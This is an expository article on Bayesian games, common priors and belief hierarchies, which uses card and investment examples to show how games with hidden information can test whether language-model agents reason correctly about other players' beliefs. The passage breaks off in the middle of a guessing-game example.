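# Bayesian games and belief hierarchies as standards for testing how AI agents reason about hidden information

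## What hidden information is in a game, and how a game becomes a test

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several decision-makers affect one another's results and each knows something the others do not. Card players see only their own hands, and a firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the model in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). A belief hierarchy describes what a player believes about the facts, what that player believes about the other players' beliefs, and so on. Both are exact enough for a researcher to calculate what a rational player with given information should believe and do, and then compare an AI agent with the result. These agents are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

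### A small card game and its vocabulary

Ruth and Omar each put one coin into a pot. Ruth draws a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and looks at it without showing Omar. She may bet a second coin or give up the pot. If she bets, Omar may call by adding a second coin, or fold and let her take the pot. If he calls, Ruth shows her card, and she wins the pot if it is high while Omar wins it if it is low. Ruth's winnings in coins are listed below, and Omar's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

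| | Omar calls | Omar folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth bets with a high card | +2 | +1 |
| Ruth bets with a low card | −2 | +1 |
| Ruth gives up | −1 | −1 |

(If Ruth gives up, Omar has nothing to decide, so the last row holds the same number twice.)

Ruth and Omar are the *players*. An *action* is a move a player can make at some point in the game, such as calling. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Ruth's payoff is +1 when she bets and Omar folds. Ruth's card is *private information*, meaning something relevant to the game that one player knows and another does not.

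Players often have to choose before they know which payoff they will get, so they multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add the results. The sum is the *expected payoff*. If Omar calls half of all bets, a bet with a low card has an expected payoff of ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −½, which is half a coin better than giving up.

A *strategy* is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might face. Ruth's strategy might be to bet with a high card and give up with a low one, but an observant Omar would soon learn to fold whenever she bets. Betting on every card is no better, since he would then call every time. Ruth does best to be unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates the same need with matching pennies, in which two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other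 if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee will lose, so each player randomises. A *mixed strategy* is a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities. For example, Ruth might always bet with a high card and bet with a low card with probability one third.

A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes. If Omar is sure that Ruth never bluffs, his best response to a bet is to fold and lose one coin instead of two. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In this game's equilibrium, Ruth bets all her high cards and a third of her low ones, and Omar calls two bets in three. Because Omar calls that often, Ruth loses one coin on average with a low card whether she bets or gives up, so she can't gain by bluffing more or less often.

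Omar still has to decide what a bet tells him about the card. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for this: multiply the initial probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then divide by the total. Ruth always bets a high card and bets a low one with probability 1/3, so after a bet

P(high | bet) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = ¾.

The result of such an update is a *posterior*. This one is an *equilibrium posterior* because it assumes that Ruth plays her equilibrium strategy. If she never bluffed, the same formula would give 1. At exactly ¾, Omar loses one coin on average whether he calls or folds, so he is willing to mix the two.

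### Unknown facts and unseen moves

Omar knows the rules, the payoffs and the odds of the draw, but not the outcome of one chance event. Game theorists call this *imperfect information*, which means that a player has not seen some earlier move by an opponent or by chance. *Incomplete information* means that a player does not fully know the game itself. In Harsanyi's example, two firms are in a price war, and neither knows the other's costs or financial reserves. Neither can tell how much profit a given pair of prices would bring its rival, so it doesn't know what the rival wants. Each firm is also unsure how much its rival knows about the firm's own finances.

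Players may not know what physical result their choices will produce, how much they or others value that result, or which actions an opponent has available. Some cases fit more than one of these descriptions, such as an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. Harsanyi argued that every case can be reduced to uncertainty about payoffs. He then turned incomplete information into imperfect information by supposing that chance assigns each firm its costs before play begins, much as Ruth draws her card.

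Treating an unknown fact as a draw with stated odds is useful to a tester, who can then use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief about it. The rule applies to a rival firm's costs just as it does to a card. If nothing at all were known about the rival, nobody could compute the correct belief.

### Why stories make a weak test

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and their standard test of it is a story about a false belief. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket has separated what Sally believes from what is true. Researchers later gave such stories to language models, and by early 2023 one of them, Michal Kosinski, had concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

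A model may have seen the test during training. GPT-4 reached human level on a collection of false-belief tasks drawn from earlier research, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), those tasks were probably in its training data. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) observe that even if a model hasn't seen the exact story, the structure and wording of a familiar kind of task can lead it to the right answer without reasoning about the character's mental state. As an alternative, they built a word-matching game for pairs of models.

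Small changes to a story can make a model fail a test it had passed. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts from a story that GPT-3.5 had passed, in which Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was made transparent, the model still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. In other versions, the figure was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. A differently worded question about the transparent bag produced "popcorn" at 58 per cent, though in an earlier draft a stray double space in the prompt had reversed that result. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score suggests, just as a machine that gets a hundred easy products right and then fails on 213 × 261 has not learned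 to multiply.

Later models are more robust than GPT-3.5. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1 on new stories based on Ullman's principles, since the originals were by then public. The models passed most of them, but nearly all failed on two kinds of alteration, in which a character returns to a room where the moved object is in plain sight. In one story, a flower has been moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that the owner would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. The transcript fits a simpler explanation just as well, that the model recognized a familiar type of story and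 gave the usual answer. There were only two stories of each kind, and newer models may well pass them, though by then these stories will be public too.

A more serious weakness is that a model can correctly say what someone believes without using that answer for anything else. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories about people in everyday situations who are unaware of something. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models are asked whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. Strong models, including GPT-5, answered more than 95 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly but scored at least 30 percentage points lower when predicting what the person would do. One early reasoning model, o1-preview, did better, scoring 84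 per cent on behaviour.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found a wider gap in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4 per cent on knowledge and 28.9 per cent on behaviour in the same stories. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 per cent. The model mostly picked what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, even though it had just said that she didn't know. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, so at least part of the failure came from not using an inference it could make. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the rest reflects a missing ability.

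In Mary's case, the model is still only predicting someone else's behaviour. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested what models do when they make the choice themselves. They had older open models play a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeated a single move, such as rock. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97 per cent of the time. Yet it spread its own choices almost evenly over the three moves and earned about one point per round less than the best reply would have, the same loss as from guessing blindly. If it had acted on its own predictions, the loss would have been about a twentieth of a point. Riemer and colleagues note that we take it for granted that a person who can predict an opponent will use the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a deeper objection to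 story tests than leaked questions. That seems right, because using a brand-new story would solve the problem of leaks but not close the gap.

### From a game to a test

In a game, the agent is a participant and can gain or lose by what it infers. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to prefer games to stories. Another is that the experimenter can vary how sophisticated the opponent is. Suppose a language model takes Omar's seat.

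The tester begins by fixing what each player knows. The prompt tells the model the rules, the odds of the draw and that Ruth has bet, but not what card she holds. A language model combined with a fixed prompt, a list of allowed actions and any memory of earlier play is a *language-model agent*, and the test measures this whole combination. Memory needs particular care because game theory normally assumes that players remember all their own past moves, while the agent has only the history that the tester supplies.

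The tester next needs a *reference*, the play and beliefs to compare with the agent's. In equilibrium, Omar has a posterior of ¾ on the high card and calls two times in three. Larger games need an algorithm to compute the reference. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) ran theirs on the same game software that their agents played, so that no discrepancy between the agents and the reference could come from two versions of the rules.

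The agent then acts many times, because a single call is little evidence of whether it follows a strategy that should call two times in three. The tester records each decision and the information available at that point. Final winnings alone are a bad guide to how well the agent reasons because, as Kingston and colleagues write, under uncertainty "a poor decision still wins its share of hands". If Omar calls and Ruth turns over a low card, he wins two coins however badly he reasoned.

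The tester may also ask the agent what it believes. The answer is a *stated belief*, which is distinct from the belief implied by the agent's action. Kingston and colleagues ask for it in a separate request after the agent acts, and do not show the agent which action it chose, so that it cannot adjust its answer to match. The stated belief may still differ from the one that produced the action, and the action may not have come from any single belief.

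The last step is to measure the gaps. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a high card at 50 per cent and folds. The fold alone looks reasonable, because Omar folds a third of the time in equilibrium. But the stated belief is 25 points too low, and given that belief the agent should have called, since calling breaks even on average and folding loses a coin. The agent misjudged the chance of a high card and then acted wrongly on its own estimate, and a test that recorded only the fold would have missed both errors.

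Games can leak into training data as well. Rock-paper-scissors is at least as famous as Sally and Anne, and Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of its moves with arbitrary letters because models are biased towards the usual words. But a tester can change the numbers in a game and recompute the answer. If Ruth's bet and Omar's matching call both go up from one coin to two, she should bluff with half her low cards, he should call half the time, and his posterior after a bet drops from ¾ to ⅔. An agent that memorised the old solution will be wrong by a known amount.

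### Three references

Researchers compare agents with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, with equilibrium play and with human beings, and the choice can decide whether an agent passes. The *ideal Bayesian reasoner* updates by Bayes' rule on everything it has observed and then chooses a best response. That response depends on what it assumes about the opponent. If it knows that Ruth never bluffs, it folds to every bet. *Equilibrium play* calls two bets in three however Ruth actually plays, so it requires no knowledge of her habits. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it also protects Omar against the worst she could do, but it passes up easy winnings from a weak opponent. Llama-2's even spread over rock, paper and scissors was close to perfect equilibrium play but a poor reply to an opponent who never changed its move. Kingston and colleagues use both standards. The top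 of their scale is an ideal Bayesian agent whose beliefs are computed as though the opponent were playing the equilibrium.

*Human play* requires no theory of what is rational. The tester gives people the same game and records what they do. Sohail and colleagues had 251 people play rock-paper-scissors or the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to shirk and an employer chooses whether to check. The people faced the same computer opponents as the models. People do not always reason to the end of a problem, so an agent can match them and still be wrong, or differ from them because it played better. Human play is still the natural comparison when the agent will play with or against people, who may not play the equilibrium.

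## Types and common priors

In Harsanyi's price war, a firm setting its price must estimate its rival's costs. It must also estimate what the rival thinks about the firm's own costs, since the rival's price will depend on that. The rival reasons the same way, so the firm should consider what the rival thinks the firm thinks about the rival's costs, and so on with no natural place to stop. Harsanyi called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and he blamed the regress for game theory's slow progress with incomplete information. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. With five players, each must form four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones, and every second-order expectation is a probability distribution over another player's probability distributions. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define such objects properly,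 but he expected any model built from them to be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

### A lottery in place of the regress

Harsanyi combined everything a player privately knows and believes into a single label, the player's *type*. A firm's type, for example, includes its costs, its financial reserves and what it has learned about its rival. The lottery before play assigns each player a type from a probability distribution that all the players know, and each player sees only their own type.

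To see how this disposes of the regress, suppose that two players can each be type H or type L, and that chance draws the pair with these probabilities:

| | Player 2 is H | Player 2 is L |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is H | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player 1 is L | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If player 1 is H, only the top row is possible, so player 1's first-order belief is that player 2 is also H with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. For the second-order belief, player 1 works out what each type of opponent would think. An H opponent would assign probability 0.8 to player 1 being H, and an L opponent would assign 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Player 1 therefore thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the probability player 2 assigns is 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.2. The third-order and all later beliefs follow by the same arithmetic. The four prior probabilities determine the whole infinite sequence,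 so it does not have to be written out.

A type thus stands for a complete belief hierarchy. (A single "universal" set of types is large enough to hold every hierarchy whose levels fit together, as Manea explains in the lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2016).)

The lottery can be hypothetical. Harsanyi also pictured it as the selection of players from large populations of possible firms, some with high costs and some with low. The odds are then those that an outside observer with exactly the information the players share would give. The lottery must produce the beliefs that each player actually has. If a firm thinks its rival has an 80 per cent chance of being H, the lottery must give an H rival a probability of 0.8, conditional on the firm's own type. Harsanyi argued that a player who follows Bayes' rule uses a personal probability of 0.8 exactly as he would use a known frequency of the same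 size, so players should make the same choices in the original situation and the lottery version.

### The formal game

In Manea's notation, a Bayesian game is a list (N, A, Θ, T, u, p):

- N is the set of players.
- A contains the actions open to each player.
- Θ is the set of possible *payoff parameters*, the facts other than the players' actions that affect what they win or lose. The true one is θ.
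- T contains the possible types of each player, and tᵢ is a type of player i.
- uᵢ(θ, a) is player i's payoff when the facts are θ and the players take the actions a.
- pᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the probability that player i, when of type tᵢ, gives to the facts being θ and the other players having the types t₋ᵢ.

Payoff parameters are separate from types because there may be facts that no player knows. When two oil companies bid for the same field, each company's type might be its own geological survey, while θ is the amount of oil in the ground.

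The list includes each type's beliefs but no lottery. A game has a *common prior* if conditioning a single probability distribution π, over the facts and all the players' types, on each player's own type gives that type's beliefs, so that pᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = π(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for every player and type. The four numbers in the table above make up π.

A strategy gives an action for each type a player might be. The strategies s form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ,

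E[uᵢ(θ, sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(θ, aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ].

E is the expected value under the beliefs of type tᵢ. The left side is the payoff that type expects from following its strategy, and the right side is the payoff it expects from switching to aᵢ while everyone else keeps the same strategy. The inequality must hold for every type of every player. If there are finitely many players, types and actions, and players can use mixed strategies, at least one such equilibrium exists.

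The inequality takes the *interim* view, which is the view of a player who has learned his own type but not the others'. This view treats each type as a separate player, an idea that the economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi. The two-player game with types H and L becomes a game among four players, two of whom are selected at random to act. The *ex ante* view is that of a player who has not yet learned his type and picks a plan that gives an action for each type. His expected payoff is an average over his types, weighted by their probabilities. When every type has a positive probability, improving the choice of any one type improves the average, so the two views give the same equilibria. The equilibria can differ if some type has probability zero, because a plan can include a bad action for that type without lowering the average.

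The interim view is usually more useful for testing, because an agent normally decides after seeing its card and the inequality gives a separate standard for each card. The inequality also requires only the beliefs of each type, so it still applies to players who do not share a prior.

### Whether to invest

Suppose the two players in the table must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to invest in a joint project. An H type who invests gains 1 if the other player also invests and loses 2 if not. An L type who invests loses money whatever the other player does. A player of either type who doesn't invest gets 0.

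L types always abstain, which leaves only the H types' decision. Suppose every H type plans to invest. An H player gives 0.8 to the other being H, and therefore to the other investing, so the expected payoff from investing is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.

If all H types invest, each expects more from investing than the 0 from abstaining, so this is an equilibrium. Nobody investing is also an equilibrium, because a player who invested alone would lose 2. In a third equilibrium, each H type invests with probability 5/6. The chance that the other player invests is then 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3, which gives an H type an expected payoff of 0 from either choice.

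If the two types are instead drawn independently, with even odds for each, an H type assigns a probability of only 0.5 to the other player being H. Even if every H type invested, the expected payoff from investing would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The probability that the other player invests can't reach 2/3, so the only remaining equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

Each player has a 50 per cent chance of being H in both versions. The versions differ only in what a player can infer about the other's type from their own, and this difference determines whether investing can ever be rational. If a tester's prompt gives only the 50 per cent chances, the correct action for an H type is undetermined.

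Even when the prompt gives all four probabilities, a tester using the first version also can't tell from the action alone why an H-type agent abstained. The agent may have miscalculated, or it may expect the other player to abstain too. Abstaining is a best response whenever the agent thinks an H opponent would invest with probability below 5/6. A tester who compares the agent with the more profitable equilibrium would count abstaining as an error, even though it fits the other equilibrium. The tester can avoid this problem by telling the agent how the other player will behave, or by asking the agent what it expected.

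### What it takes to share a prior

In a finite model, there is always a prior that yields a given player's beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The common prior assumption requires a single prior to yield every player's beliefs.

Players' beliefs can easily fail to come from a common prior. Suppose player 1 believes that the types tend to match, as in the table, while player 2 believes that they are independent. No single distribution can produce both sets of beliefs, because it would have to make the types both correlated and independent. When two players have two types each, their beliefs consist of four probabilities, one for each type. A distribution over the four possible pairs has only three free numbers, since the four probabilities must add up to one. The beliefs must therefore satisfy an exact equation to come from a common prior, and beliefs picked at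 random would almost never satisfy it. In larger models, the share of belief combinations that qualify can be large or small. Hellman and Samet's *How common are common priors?* traces this to how the players' information is arranged.

An equilibrium can still exist without a common prior. If player 2 thinks the types are independent, player 2 never invests, for the reason given above. If player 1 knows this, player 1 also abstains, despite believing that an H opponent is likely. To compute this equilibrium, a tester would have to specify each player's beliefs and what each player knows about the other's beliefs.

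Harsanyi called games with a common prior "consistent" and the rest "inconsistent". In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he showed that the prior of a consistent game is essentially unique, and argued for using consistent models unless there is a special reason not to. His underlying view, which economists call the Harsanyi doctrine, was that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs.

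### Agreeing to disagree

The best-known consequence of the doctrine is a theorem from Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics was so simple.

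His example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people initially consider every possible bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. By Bayes' rule, the first now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

In a harder version, neither person knows how many tosses the other has made. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail also arrives at 2/3, so the other person can no longer infer the evidence from that figure. Each may reasonably give more weight to his own tosses, and their revised figures may still differ. They can then announce the new figures and revise again. The theorem implies that they will repeat this until the two figures are the same.

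To prove this, let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people, and let A be the event they are estimating. P divides into pieces P₁, P₂ and so on, one for each thing the first person might have observed. The first person's posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number q₁ on every piece. If p is the prior, then p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ) for each piece. Adding up the pieces gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P), so q₁ is the probability of A given P. The same argument shows that the second person's posterior, q₂, is also the probability of A given P. Since they share the prior p, q₁ = q₂.

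Two people with a common prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, of which a is the true one. The first person learns only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}. The second learns only whether it is d. Each then estimates the probability that the state is a or d. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But the second person can't exclude c, and in c the first person would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Their posteriors are therefore not common knowledge and can continue to differ. So if a tester privately shows each of two agents the other's estimate, a remaining difference is not necessarily a mistake.

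*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman, 2014) identifies four further assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the people share, that each updates on it by conditioning, that each updates only on truths, and that anyone who knows something also knows that he knows it. Lederman weakened each assumption in turn and built examples in which people with the same prior, whose posteriors are common knowledge, still disagree. The first assumption is the most important for a test, because two agents may have received the same odds without either knowing that the other received them.

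### The dispute over the assumption

People often disagree openly, even when they respect one another's judgement. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) treats this as perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors, since an assumption that rules out public disagreement will fail to explain much of what happens in the world. Aumann anticipated the objection in 1976 and replied that people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Lederman's examples weaken the objection further by showing that people can disagree in public without having different priors.

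Morris also asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities. In the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, both are personal to the decision-maker. A frequent defence of common priors is that modellers could explain any behaviour if they could give everyone a different prior. But Hédoin (2016) observes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that they can already do much the same by giving people different tastes.

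The economist Faruk Gul made a different criticism, about what a prior is. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) had shown that rational players with a common prior over everything relevant, including their own choices, will behave as though each were following advice from a shared signal, with no reason to ignore it. Aumann presented this kind of equilibrium as a consequence of Bayesian rationality itself. In response, Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) distinguished two readings of the model. On the first, the players really held their prior beliefs at an earlier time, before any of them learned anything private. Gul saw nothing in Bayesian rationality to make those beliefs the same for everyone. On the second, the model is only a compact way of writing down the players' current belief hierarchies. Gul argued that a claim about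 beliefs at an earlier time then has no meaning, because there was no such time.

Aumann answered in the same year. According to Hédoin, he maintained that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since arguments from axioms often rely on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". He also proved that a common prior follows from two principles, that people with the same information assign the same probabilities and that they update by Bayes' rule. Hédoin finds this circular because the first principle restates the common prior assumption. That seems right, although the proof does identify where the two sides differ. Aumann added that nobody had given evidence of people with commonly known but different priors. Hédoin offers the example of sports betting, where people with the same information take opposite sides.

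Bets also provide an answer to Gul's charge that the common prior assumption is meaningless. In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) discuss an example from Gul. In a version with Ruth and Omar, Ruth knows whether it is raining and Omar does not. Omar puts the chance of rain at either 40 or 50 per cent, and Ruth considers those two figures equally likely whether it is raining or not. All of this is common knowledge. No common prior could produce these beliefs. Since Ruth's beliefs about Omar's figure are the same in either weather, the weather and his figure would be independent under a common prior, and Omar would give the same chance of rain whatever his type.

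Now suppose Ruth offers to sell Omar a contract that pays him the following number of coins:

| | Omar's figure is 40% | Omar's figure is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

Ruth expects to pay out 11 coins, whatever the weather. Omar expects to receive 12, whichever figure he holds. At a price of 11.5 coins, each expects to gain half a coin, and this is common knowledge between them. Bonanno and Nehring proved that two people's beliefs are compatible with a common prior, in a slightly weakened sense, exactly when they cannot agree to disagree in this way. The result lets us state the common prior assumption in terms of present beliefs, without an earlier stage. It does not show that the assumption is true of real people, who do place such bets.

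### Where a test gets its prior

A card game is the easiest case for a tester. It has a deck and a moment before the deal, so Gul's first reading is literally correct. The tester can make the prior common by giving all the players the same odds and telling them that everyone has those odds. An agent that ignores them has failed to use information it received, whether or not one accepts the Harsanyi doctrine.

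Hédoin notes that a person's estimate of the chances in a lottery depends on believing that the lottery is fair, which someone else might doubt. An AI agent could similarly suspect a trick in the prompt. Asking the agent for its probabilities before it sees its card would help reveal such a suspicion.

Many situations that testers would like to use don't come with known probabilities, as a deck of cards does. A prompt might describe a negotiation with a supplier who could be honest or desperate, or might say only that two players' types "tend to match". The tester then has to choose a probability to compute a reference. Suppose the tester chooses 0.8 for the investment game and the agent settles on 0.6, which is equally consistent with the prompt. By the agent's estimate, investing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 even if all H types invest. The agent abstains, which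 is rational given that estimate, but doesn't match the reference, in which H types invest.

A tester can identify some mistakes without an agreed prior. An L type that invests is wrong whatever it believes, because investing loses it money in every case. A tester can also check how an agent revises its beliefs, whatever prior it started with. In the card game from the previous section, suppose Omar knows that Ruth bets all her high cards and a third of her low ones, but not how many high cards are in the deck. Ruth is three times as likely to bet with a high card as with a low one, so her bet should triple his odds that she has a high card. If an agent in his seat begins at 30 per cent, it should move to 9/16, or about 56 per cent. That is correct for its prior, even though it is 19 points below the posterior for an evenly divided deck. The agent should then call every time, since calling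 is better than folding whenever the chance of a high card is below 75 per cent. An agent that moved from 30 to 46 per cent would be wrong whatever the true mix of the deck, because it would only have doubled its odds.

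## Beliefs about other players' beliefs

An agent in Omar's seat can judge the odds of a high card correctly and still misread Ruth. Whether she bluffs depends on how often she expects him to fold, and that depends on what she thinks he believes about her card. Harsanyi's types encode such beliefs without anyone having to write them out. But a tester who wants to ask an agent about them, or check that its answers are consistent, needs an exact definition of each level of belief.

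### From one level to the next

Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over a set X. For two players, Manea defines each level in terms of the one below:

- A first-order belief is a distribution over the facts, so it belongs to Δ(Θ).
- A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of the facts and a first-order belief that the other player might hold. It belongs to Δ(Θ × Δ(Θ)).
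- A third-order belief covers the facts, the other player's first-order belief and the other player's second-order belief.

In general, X₀ = Θ and Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ × Δ(Xₙ₋₁) for n ≥ 1. A belief of order n is a probability distribution over Xₙ₋₁, and a belief hierarchy is the sequence of a player's beliefs of every order.

A second-order belief should cover the facts and the other player's beliefs jointly. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explain why covering only the other player's beliefs would lose information. In a version of their example, Ruth and Omar want to meet, and each goes to either the station or the café. Ruth thinks Omar is equally likely to go to either place. She also thinks he is sure where she will be, and that he is equally likely to be sure of the station or of the café. This doesn't tell us whether she considers him rational, because she could think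 that he goes where he expects to find her or that he always goes to the other place. To tell which, we need her joint distribution over where he goes and where he expects her to be.

In the investment game, an H-type player 1 assigns probability 0.8 to player 2 being an H-type who assigns 0.8 to player 1 being H, and probability 0.2 to player 2 being an L-type who assigns 0.2. A tester may prefer to ask for a single number, such as the average probability player 1 expects player 2 to assign, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At the next level, player 1 considers what probability player 2 expects player 1 to assign to player 2 being H. An H-type player 2 expects 0.68 and an L-type expects 0.32, so player 1's average is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608. Each further level brings the figure closer to 0.5, the probability of H before either player learned their type.

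If chance draws the two types independently, the answer is 0.5 at every level, so an agent could answer a fourth-order question correctly without any nested reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) raises the same problem for theory-of-mind tests that use stories, since nested wording does not guarantee that a question needs nested reasoning. Its benchmark, HOPTOM, therefore assigns each question an order based on the information needed to answer it. When language models got a nested question wrong, they often retrieved evidence that supported a shallower chain of beliefs. In the investment game, this mistake would produce 0.8 instead of 0.68. But an agent could also answer 0.8 because it is the most likely value of player 2's probability, so the tester should ask explicitly for the average or the whole distribution.

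### Levels that fit together

A second-order belief assigns probabilities to combinations of the facts and the other player's beliefs, so it also implies a first-order belief about the facts alone. The implied probability of each possible set of facts is the sum of its probabilities over everything the other player might believe. *Coherence* requires this implied belief to match the player's first-order belief, and requires each higher-order belief to agree in the same way with the one below it.

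Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.8 to player 2 being type H. Later it assigns 0.5 to player 2 being an H whose belief about the agent is 0.8, and 0.1 to player 2 being an H with any other belief about the agent. The last two probabilities should add up to 0.8 but add up to 0.6, so the agent has contradicted itself. The tester can count this as an error without knowing the correct prior.

A player with coherent beliefs might still think the other player's beliefs are incoherent. No single distribution would then represent the other player's beliefs, and the first player would have no definite beliefs to respond to. Game theorists therefore also assume that coherence is common knowledge. The hierarchies that satisfy both conditions make up the *universal type space*.

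The mathematicians Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that this set works as a set of types in Harsanyi's sense. In 1993, the economists Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a version with weaker assumptions about the facts. They first use a theorem of Kolmogorov's to combine the levels of a coherent hierarchy, which agree with each other, into one distribution over the facts and the other player's possible hierarchies. They then add common knowledge of coherence, so that each hierarchy in the universal space corresponds to exactly one distribution over the facts and the other player's hierarchies in that space, and vice versa.

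This result answers two doubts about types. The first is that the definition looks circular, since a type includes beliefs about other players' types. The theorem builds types from the facts alone, and these types include such beliefs. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1996) describes the second doubt, that a modeller who fixes a set of types may miss some possible player. The universal space contains every coherent hierarchy, so types can in principle describe any situation of incomplete information.

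The proofs require the set of facts to have some mathematical structure. Heifetz and Samet found that a coherent hierarchy on a less structured set may not correspond to any type, although they proved that a universal space exists for such sets too. This problem does not arise when the list of facts is finite, such as the cards in a deck.

The theorem does not guarantee that a particular small set of types is adequate. A tester who uses the H/L table assumes that every H type assigns probability exactly 0.8 to the other player being H, and that this is common knowledge. An agent that thinks some H types might assign 0.7 has a coherent hierarchy that the table does not include.

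A tester could use bets to find out an agent's belief hierarchy. Dekel and Siniscalchi suggest letting player 1 bet on what player 2 will do, then letting player 2 bet on player 1's actions and bets, and so on. They warn that this changes the game, because the bets are new actions with their own payoffs. Players might then expect different behaviour from one another than they would without the bets.

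### One hierarchy, two answers

Two sets of types that produce the same hierarchies can lead to different predictions, so hierarchies are not always all that matters. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) gives an example that can be told as a guessing game. A coin lies under a cup, and heads and tails are equally likely. Omar calls heads or tails and scores nothing either way. Ruth can take 0.6 points for certain or bet on Omar, which gives her 1 point if his call is right and 0 if it is wrong.

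With no further information, Omar's call is independent of the coin, so he is right half the time. The bet is therefore worth 0.5, and Ruth takes the 0.6 in every equilibrium.

Now give each player a private slip of paper marked A or B, with all four pairs of slips equally likely. The slips are related to the coin as follows:

| Chance of heads | Omar holds A | Omar holds B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth holds A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
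| Ruth holds B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ruth learns nothing about the coin from her slip alone, because Omar's letter is as likely to match hers as to differ. She still gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does Omar. Each can work this out about the other, and it is common knowledge that both give heads a probability of 1/2, as it was without the slips. The two versions therefore have the same belief hierarchy about the coin.

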